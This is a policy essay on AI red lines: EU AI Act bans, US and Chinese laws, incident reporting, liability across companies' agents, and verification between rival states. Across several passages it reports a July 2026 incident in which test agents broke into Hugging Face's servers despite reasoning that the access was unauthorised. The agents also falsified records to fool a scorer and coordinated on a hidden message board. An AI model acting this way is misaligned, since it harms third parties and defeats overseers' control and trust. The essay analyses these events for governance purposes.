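The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of AI red lines in binding law. Article 5 has ten prohibitions, eight of which have applied since 2 February 2025. IAPP's *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect* gives a short list of these eight, but the conditions in the Act's own wording matter. Leaving aside some exceptions, the eight cover AI systems that:

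- manipulate or deceive people into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that causes significant harm
- score people on their social behaviour, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
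- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer emotions at work or in education
- use biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for the police

These are mostly dignity limits, and none of them forbids an agent from breaking into computers, copying itself or resisting shutdown. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* classes 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional, and the conditions leave gaps. For example, an agent that waits until its user is tired before suggesting an expensive hotel is manipulating her, but an extra €60 on the bill is probably not the "significant harm" that the ban requires.

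A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The 7% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million. For small companies the Act uses the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000, which may not deter it from undercutting a more careful rival.

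### Who enforces it, and against whom

National authorities could impose these fines from 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act alongside them a year later, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports.

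Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

Suppose OpenAI sells an AI travel agent built on its own model, and a start-up in Lisbon sells another built on the same model. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI's agent, and a Portuguese authority would supervise the start-up's. A hotel in Vienna that dealt with both through its own agent would answer to an Austrian authority. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system that the AI Office supervises, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and an agent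 can do a lot in that time. Once the AI Office acts, it can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and take a system off the market.

The amended Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also applies to foreign providers and users when people in the EU use the system's output. A Californian company therefore can't avoid Article 5 by running its agent on servers in Nevada, although a fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no European office or assets.

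The Act does not cover military, defence or national security systems. It also exempts most research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The pre-market exemption matters because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a company's internal test.

### How far the wording covers agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which clearly includes an AI travel agent. However, Article 5 restricts the people and organisations that sell or use a system, not the system's behaviour as such.

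The ban on manipulation covers techniques that have the "effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, as well as those with that objective. A company can therefore breach it even if nobody at the company chose the technique its agent used.

The ban on social scoring is harder to apply. If hotel agents swap notes such as "paid late" until a guest can't find a room, an authority could argue that the result is disproportionate, but it would also have to identify who provided or used the scoring system. Each hotel could reply that its agent had only recorded a fact and read messages.

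A separate rule covers one of the dignity limits more directly. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act refers to the people concerned, not just customers, so a receptionist who takes a call from an AI travel agent should be covered. The rule gives less protection to a night porter who receives the agent's request second-hand, as a message "from the guest".

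### A new ban in just over a year

The newest red lines in Article 5 concern "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They were added to a bill meant mainly to reduce the burden of the AI Act. The European Commission proposed that bill on 19 November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused worldwide outrage by producing sexualised images of people who had not consented, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Members of the European Parliament then put a ban into their amendments, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

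Parliament and the EU governments reached a deal on 7 May, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December. That was 378 days after the first proposal, which is quick for EU law. It helped that the harm was visible, the victims were identifiable and few companies wanted to defend the product.

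The regulation also covers general image generators, which can produce such pictures although nobody built them for that purpose. A provider may not sell a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users break the law only if making the material is their purpose.

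The rule against purpose-built apps works as a red line, because no benefit can justify selling one. The rule for general systems is closer to a capability threshold, since a provider may sell a capable system once it has adequate safeguards. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires the judgement that a fixed rule is supposed to avoid. For example, a company and a regulator can disagree about whether a filter that blocks 99% of requests is adequate.

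The rest of the wording is narrow. For adults, the ban covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. It leaves out cartoons, medical images made with consent and simple changes such as brightening an existing picture. The regulation's preamble cites victims' human dignity as one reason for the ban, but the prohibition itself doesn't mention it. An inspector has to decide whether a picture is realistic and whether the person consented, which is much easier than deciding whether the picture is degrading.

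The duty on providers also makes the ban useful for agents. Suppose a shopping agent sends a customer's photograph to another company's image agent to show her wearing a new coat, and the image agent returns a nude picture of her. Neither the customer nor the shop wanted this, so neither has broken the rule on use. The image agent's provider may still have broken the law if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were poor.

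Companies do not yet have final guidance on the new prohibitions. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 do not cover them. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The fines already apply, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that they are the Act's highest, at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

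### The duties that the same regulation postponed

The regulation that added these bans also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they manage the risks, keep records and allow human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 12 months for AI inside regulated products. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, employment, border control and access to essential services. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

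The European Union says it delayed the rules because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and many countries had not set up their authorities. Enforcing unfinished rules would have raised costs and favoured companies with large legal departments. But the delay means, for example, that a benefits office whose agent refuses an injured worker's claim will not have to meet the Act's human oversight duties for another year.

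Systems already on sale are also exempt. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a program that ranks job applicants before the deadline, it may generally go on selling identical copies without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches a week after the deadline has to comply from the start. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also rewards them for launching early and then changing as little as possible.

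### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law that sets red lines for the most capable models. California and New York have passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed others. The table compares the main rules with those in the EU and China.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
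| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | In force, with AI Office enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
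| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in Congress in July 2026 | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | No fixed period | Set mainly by other laws |

California's law makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents. A developer can be fined for violating its framework, but if it weakens the framework, it has to publish and explain the change. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and moved closer to California's approach. Both laws make companies more open about their limits, but don't hold competitors to the same ones.

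California's law might not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident either. It requires reports of loss of control that causes death or injury, and of harm from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, mainly to fool an automatic scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies.

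The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown and send inspectors to confirm it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied, though the company could still go to court.

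The bill reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but the draft text is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the incident. This may explain a large gap in the bill, which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but Congress would do better to state in the text that the exclusion covers what happens inside the test environment and ends when an agent leaves it.

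Two other bills are before Congress. One would make developers report safety incidents, and the other, the FRONTIER AI Act, has support from both parties, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A draft federal law published in June would override state AI laws for three years. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026) quotes a critic who thinks the draft's federal rules don't justify stopping states from passing their own. A single federal law would hold competitors across the country to the same rules, which 50 state laws may not. But if Congress replaced the state laws with weak rules, all competitors would be free to ignore the limits.

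China has several binding measures instead of one general AI statute. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures ban content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state, along with discrimination and violations of other people's rights. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

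China's privacy law covers part of the dignity limit on automated decisions. If a decision made only by a machine significantly affects someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse the decision. This could help an applicant whose claim an agent has rejected. On safety, a framework published in September 2025 discusses the danger that people will lose control of AI, but it isn't binding.

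The Interim Measures mainly cover what a service generates and contain little about what an agent may do to another company's computers, although ordinary laws against hacking still apply. They also don't cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The EU's exemption for testing, the American bill's exclusion and China's focus on public services make sense for a model that only answers questions in a laboratory, but less sense for an agent that can reach the internet during a test.

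### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI company

Most countries have to regulate models that companies elsewhere have built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 19 countries and the EU. It leaves out the United States and China because the leading developers are based there. Five researchers did the work between 8 June and 30 July 2026, reading original laws, guidance, strategies and bills instead of summaries. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. When a full search found no rule, the researchers recorded the absence as a result.

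A study of 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and more than half of the binding ones came from the EU and Brazil. Ten of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. The sample wasn't random and the study excluded defence, so these figures don't describe the whole world. The researchers used AI tools to help extract much of the data.

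The campaigners who organised the Global Call name six areas where they see agreement on red lines, but only 43% of the 127 prohibitions fall within them. Most of the prohibitions that the researchers matched to these areas concern manipulation or children's safety, and none deals with AI control of critical infrastructure. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, mainly from non-binding documents.

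Ninety of the 127 prohibitions restrict a use, 24 restrict a capability and 13 forbid a particular result. The main reason most restrict uses seems to be that governments built on laws they already had. A country with a law against sexual images of children can extend it to generated images by changing a few words, but it usually has no earlier law on how well a computer program may hack. Another reason is that about four in five of the bodies responsible for AI were set up for something else. For example, a financial regulator can give orders to the banks it supervises, but not to a model developer in California.

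Regulating how AI models are used may also be a reasonable choice, because a country that can't inspect a model during training can still control how its hospitals and banks use it. The drawback is that the authorities can usually act only after somebody has misused the model.

Detection is the weakest part. In 56% of the prohibitions, the text doesn't mention any way to detect a breach. For absolute bans, the figure is 69% (27 out of 39). In the example of the two travel companies, a large fine failed because the chance of getting caught was too low, and many of these bans could fail for the same reason.

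Even strict laws can place different duties on the same developer. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have extra duties in the EU, but the model would fall outside the Korean category, so the developer could sell it in South Korea without the extra paperwork it gives European customers.

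Whether strict rules spread to other countries therefore depends on whether a company has to change the model itself or only the service it offers locally. If it trains the model to refuse requests for nude images, every copy will have that training, but if it adds a filter to its European website, customers elsewhere get the unfiltered version. A government that wants its limits to apply abroad should favour rules that change the model, although foreign customers have no say in them.

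### When a company has to report an incident

A reporting duty needs four parts: someone to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. The study found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, but only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU rules, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no model provider in the sample had a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

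The trigger for a reporting duty is often the hardest part to write. Many countries handle AI incidents through reporting channels built for something else, such as data leaks or suspicious payments. An agent that leaves a note on an unauthorised message board leaks no data and moves no money, so none of those channels would receive a report. None of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The most useful report would have been one on the first note that OpenAI's agents left, in May.

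A duty to report would work better if it applied from the first time an agent acts on another agent's unauthorised message, because by then two agents have crossed a limit together. If companies had to report every stray file, the authorities would receive too many reports about harmless ones. The company could send a short notice within three days and a full account later.

Somebody also has to compare the reports. Every reporting duty in the study covers one organisation's own systems, and nobody is responsible for noticing when the same failure occurs at several companies. Government testers should report as well. The study notes that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten of its own test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

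Penalties for failing to report can put a company in an awkward position, because an honest report may give evidence to people who want to sue it. India's guidelines promise that reports to a proposed national database will carry no threat of penalty. This should produce more reports, but extending it to a general immunity would be too generous. A government could protect the report itself and still let victims sue over the harm, using other evidence.

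### An investigation by invitation

Companies usually write their own accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI also invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to examine the July incident. Greenblatt calls the exercise an excellent precedent. The investigators had unusually good access. Their visit to OpenAI's premises was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They received the transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

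The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. That figure shows how expensive such work has become. An investigator without a laboratory's help could hardly have read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long.

OpenAI still had considerable control over the investigation. It agreed to the seven questions in advance, and it could remove any non-public information from the published account except the general scope and terms. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, except where noted in the text. The questions did not cover the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or OpenAI's plans to prevent another one, which a victim or regulator would probably ask about first.

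The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. They read the evidence with AI agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Greenblatt acknowledges that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception. A future investigation should be able to use a model from a different developer, or at least repeat part of the analysis with one.

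OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate, but a competitor with more to hide could refuse. A law requiring such investigations would have to settle several things that OpenAI decided for itself. It would define which incidents trigger an investigation and let a public body choose the investigators. The company would have to preserve its logs and the models involved. The investigators would set their own questions and publish their findings, and a judge or regulator would decide disputes about trade secrets. All large developers could pay into a common fund so that investigators would not depend on the company they were examining.

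The EU's AI Office can already demand information and evaluate general-purpose models, and it has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the American government issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. But the study of 20 jurisdictions found that eleven had a public body for evaluating AI, and only the EU's could act on its findings.

Air accident investigation offers a useful model. In the United States, a separate federal board investigates crashes, and people who sue for damages can't use its formal report as evidence. Airlines therefore have less reason to resist its questions. Victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence, and the board can draw safety lessons without waiting for a trial. An AI investigator would face the extra problem that a developer can delete the model under investigation.

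### When several companies' agents cause one harm

Suppose a traveller who uses a wheelchair asks her travel agent for a room with step-free access. The travel agent passes the request to another company's booking agent, which shortens it to "accessible". The hotel's agent takes this to mean that the building has a lift, and confirms. There are three steps between the lift and the room. The traveller falls, breaks her wrist and loses €6,000 in wages.

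Someone harmed by AI agents can't sue them, because they have no legal personality and no money. But a company can't easily avoid liability by blaming its own agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the California law stops a company from blaming another company's agent.

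The traveller has three main kinds of claim:

| Claim | Whom she could sue | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Broken contract | The company that promised her the room | It promised step-free access, and the room had steps |
| Negligence | Any of the three companies | That company was careless, and its carelessness caused the fall |
| Defective product | The maker of a faulty agent | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the fault caused the injury |

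The contract claim is the simplest because she doesn't need to know which agent changed the wording, but it works only against a company that made her a promise. Negligence is harder to prove because each company can argue its own step was reasonable. The booking company could say that everyone in the trade uses "accessible", and the hotel could say that nobody mentioned stairs. She would need matching records from all three to show where the request went wrong.

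A new EU product liability directive should make the third claim easier. Member states have to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and a claimant doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

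If the directive makes several companies liable for the same injury, the traveller can collect the full €6,000 from any one of them. That company can then try to recover the others' shares. If one of them is bankrupt, the remaining companies cover its share, not the traveller. This gives each company a reason to check whose agents it connects to, which competition on price alone doesn't provide.

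The directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so a traveller who paid €190 instead of €150 would have to rely on her contract. Companies can't use the directive, but a business in Hugging Face's position could sue for negligence or under American computer crime law, which allows civil claims. The computer crime law requires intentional access. OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in, but some of the agents reasoned that it was unauthorised and carried on. A court would have to decide whether an agent's written reasoning can count as a company's intention, and there are good arguments against treating it that way.

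EU privacy law deals better with one kind of shared harm. If several companies take part in the same unlawful handling of a passport number, each can be liable for all the damage unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. The victim still has to show that somebody broke the law and that she suffered as a result, but not which company was to blame.

Neither law deals well with harm that comes from the interaction between agents. Pricing agents at competing petrol stations may each react sensibly to the others and still leave drivers paying more, without any single product being defective. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. One possible replacement is to make the company that deals with the injured person pay first and let it recover the money from the other companies involved. This would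 be hard on a small hotel that had to sue a large developer, so the hotel would need a right to see the developer's records.

Liability also deters only companies that can pay. A start-up with €1 million in the bank has little more to lose from a €50 million judgment than from a €1 million one. Many countries address this problem among drivers by requiring them to carry insurance. A similar rule for companies whose agents deal with strangers would protect victims, and insurers would charge careless developers more, so keeping to a limit could become the cheaper choice. Insurers would first need reliable incident reports to set their prices.

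## Agreement and verification between rival states

No court can fine the United States or China for letting agents cross a red line, as one could fine a company. A limit between rival states therefore lasts only while each government believes it is better off keeping it.

### Why a state would keep to a limit

Suppose two rival states agree not to let their AI agents break into each other's computer systems. A state caught breaking the agreement would lose something, for example trade or its rival's own restraint. If it would keep what it gained from a secret break-in even when caught, it will respect the limit as long as the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the gain. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, the chance of detection has to exceed 20%.

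Secrecy lowers p, the chance of detection. If a state moves its agents to a hidden data centre and p falls from 30% to 10%, the expected loss falls from 15 to 5, which is less than the gain from cheating. To deter it, the other side would have to threaten a loss of more than 100, and it may have nothing that valuable to take away. The United States, for example, has less to threaten China with because it already restricts chip sales. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, so the United States can't threaten to cut off sales of better ones.

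Small breaches can be hard to deter because a government is unlikely to end a treaty over one stolen login. If it would, the cheating state would risk a loss of 50 for a gain of 1, and a 2% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If the government would only protest, and the cheating state loses 2 as a result, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%. Below that, a state could commit twenty small breaches and gain twice as much as from the single large one.

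False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f and the same punishment follows, an honest state also faces an expected loss, and the condition becomes (p − f) × L > G. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the probability of detection in the original example has to exceed 30% instead of 20%.

The formula leaves out how much the governments trust each other. Suppose a government will restrain its own agents only while it puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 10% or less. If its initial estimate is t, and an inspection that catches a share p of cheats finds nothing, its estimate falls to t(1 − p)/(1 − tp). A government that starts at 30% needs inspections that catch about 74% of cheats. One that starts at 60% needs about 93%, and one that starts at 10% needs no inspections at all. Rivals therefore need much better verification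 than allies do for the same agreement. The need for verification is also a reason to doubt unilateral promises. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports António Guterres's warning in September that voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

### What each means of checking can reveal

Research on verification mostly concerns the training of large models, which takes thousands of chips and several months, but agents do their damage later, when they are used. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold for powerful models, a revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and finds that all three count the computation used in training and place no duty on use. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into one model might take only 10²⁴ training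 operations in another that reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each answer. The lower figure is the strict training limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so a state could come close to keeping that limit and still field very capable agents.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four questions: whether the declared models produced the declared outputs, whether those models pass the agreed tests, whether known data centres are being used for anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres. A state that cheats will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch a false test result 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 10% of the time, the effective detection rate is 10%, half the 20% that the original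 example requires.

A declaration is a state's own account of its data centres, models and large computing jobs. For agents, it could work like a national version of the register of approved channels, listing which agents may contact foreign systems and who is responsible for them. A declaration doesn't prove what the agents do, but inspectors can check it against what they find, and any unlisted data centre is a breach regardless of what runs there. Declarations also reveal the locations of data centres to rivals, who could target them in a war.

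Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips and check them against the declaration. The draft treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. But Baker and colleagues think it is much harder to learn what a data centre does than to find it. Servers running agents that book hotel rooms look the same as servers running agents that are breaking into a hospital's computers. A visit may also reveal the building's security measures and give a spy the chance to steal a model.

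Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could offer the most complete view of what the chips are doing, by logging the code and data they handle. But each side would have to trust chips that the other may have designed, and older chips might need replacing. An alternative is a network tap, a device that records what passes along the network's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps that capture everything entering and leaving a group of AI chips, but leaves it to others to judge whether the chips' work complies with an agreement.

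Network taps suit monitoring agents better than most methods, because an agent that attacks a foreign computer has to send data out of the building. They also risk exposing the most information, since the same cables carry customers' questions and perhaps the model itself. One safeguard is to store only a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. In a dispute, the operator would hand over its own log of the traffic, and an inspector would check it against the fingerprint. The operator could still refuse, but states could agree to treat a refusal as a violation, as they generally do with nuclear inspections.

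Electrical sensors expose much less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports recordings of the current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contained training hidden inside what the operator had declared as ordinary use, which is a realistic way to cheat on a training limit. But a lawful agent and a hacking agent both count as ordinary use, so inspectors are unlikely to tell them apart from current alone.

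A small group of agents can also go undetected if its computing falls within a sensor's margin of error. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and its sensors are accurate to 2%, the operator could hide the work of 200 chips. If every eight chips can run 50 agents, those 200 could run 1,250, slightly more than the number that found one another on OpenAI's message board. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses that occupy thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else's computers. They think chip features and taps might be able to verify smaller uses, but sensors probably could not.

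Even a complete record of traffic doesn't show whether an agent had permission. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues that judging an agent's conduct takes evidence about every step: whether somebody authorised it, whether it stayed within policy, whether any lasting changes matched the permitted actions, and whether an investigator can reconstruct the sequence. The tracing tools engineers use to find faults don't prove authorisation. Records this detailed would also show a rival how a company's agents work and what its customers use them for.

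Few of these tools are ready to use against a determined government. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial production. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one author's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found a similar gap for controls on chips. The controls available now are of limited use for a treaty, and most of those best suited to one still need research or remain speculative.

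Shared tests come closer to checking how agents behave. A tester could put the other country's agents in a simulated market and count how often they break into something. UNRIC quotes Guterres's argument that when countries align their tests, "safety travels with the technology". But a state that hands over a model risks having it copied, and the test questions may reveal what the tester knows about weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests an "Evaluation Bot", an AI system that would examine the sensitive material and release only a harmless final result. The paper estimates that such a system is one to four years away. It also considers agreements on behaviour, such as a rule that a model must not help anyone violate a treaty. Inspectors could check compliance by re-running part of the model's training.

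A test covers only the model that a state presents, and a clean result can't rule out rare misconduct. Testing a company's public products would also miss a government's secret hacking operation.

People who work on AI can report what technical monitoring does not detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers would get guarantees of asylum and a way to report even under heavy state surveillance, and inspectors would interview staff on neutral ground. The draft treaty relies on whistleblowers to reveal hidden chips and banned research. Insiders may also know trade secrets unrelated to the limit, so Baker and colleagues recommend that reports be narrow in scope and not made public.

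How well this works depends on how many people know. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 100 informed staff has a 63% chance of exposure, and one with ten has less than 10%. To reach the 20% in the original example, at least 23 people have to know. A secret training run probably involves that many, but a handful of people could run a group of agents. Staff also can't report what they haven't noticed, such as a message board that agents have set up among themselves.

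Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, so they are one of the few ways to learn about secret military systems. They could intercept AI agents' messages or recruit someone inside a laboratory. The draft treaty's technical body would rely mainly on member states for such information. But a government that reveals how it knows something may lose the source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without proof. A state that sent AI agents into a rival's computers to check for violations would also violate the limit on break-ins itself.

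Agents that attack strangers leave evidence that secret training does not, because the victim has records too. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI's alarms detected it. States could agree to exchange such records after an attack, and the victim could remove private data first. The records would show what happened, but often not who was responsible. Anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model on a rented American server, and an attack from that server would seem to come from the United States.

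### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then built a vast secret programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. In the model, p stayed close to zero. The ban still has some value, because no government openly defends germ weapons today and any government that wants them has to hide the work.

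An AI agreement without verification would probably do worse than the ban on germ weapons. Many armies saw little to gain from germs, which are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. Agents are useful for almost everything an army or company does, so a state would gain more by breaking an agreement that limits them. A germ-weapons programme also needs laboratories and people who know how to grow and store the organisms, whereas someone who obtains a trained model can copy it in hours.

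The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks them. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of another, although none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017. Russia vetoed several attempts to act in the UN Security Council. The violation was detected, but Syria lost little as a result, and a small loss (L) weakens a treaty just as a low probability of detection (p) does.

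The comparison with chemical weapons fails when inspectors need to verify that software has been destroyed. They can confirm that a tonne of nerve gas is gone by watching it burn, but watching an engineer delete a model doesn't show whether copies remain. Software inspectors also have no particular substance to look for.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives its members unequal duties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The bargain has held better than many people expected, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested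 a bomb three years later. The inequality is still visible, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September China and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. Governments responded by agreeing on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not punish violations itself but refers apparent ones to states, mainly through the Security Council. An AI inspectorate could likewise detect violations and leave punishment to others. Baker and colleagues are wary of chips that can both detect a violation and shut themselves down, and suggest requiring several parties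 to approve any shutdown.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium because they are scarce, expensive and possible to count. But about eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb whoever holds it, while a chip's danger depends on what it is running. The unequal bargain would also be hard to maintain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model once a developer releases it. People can also strip out or forge the data that show where the model came from. Even if the United States and China agreed to keep a dangerous ability to themselves, a single open-weight release would give it to everyone.

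### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States was more interested in security and managing risks. Talks that serve as a symbol of good relations are easy to cancel when relations worsen.

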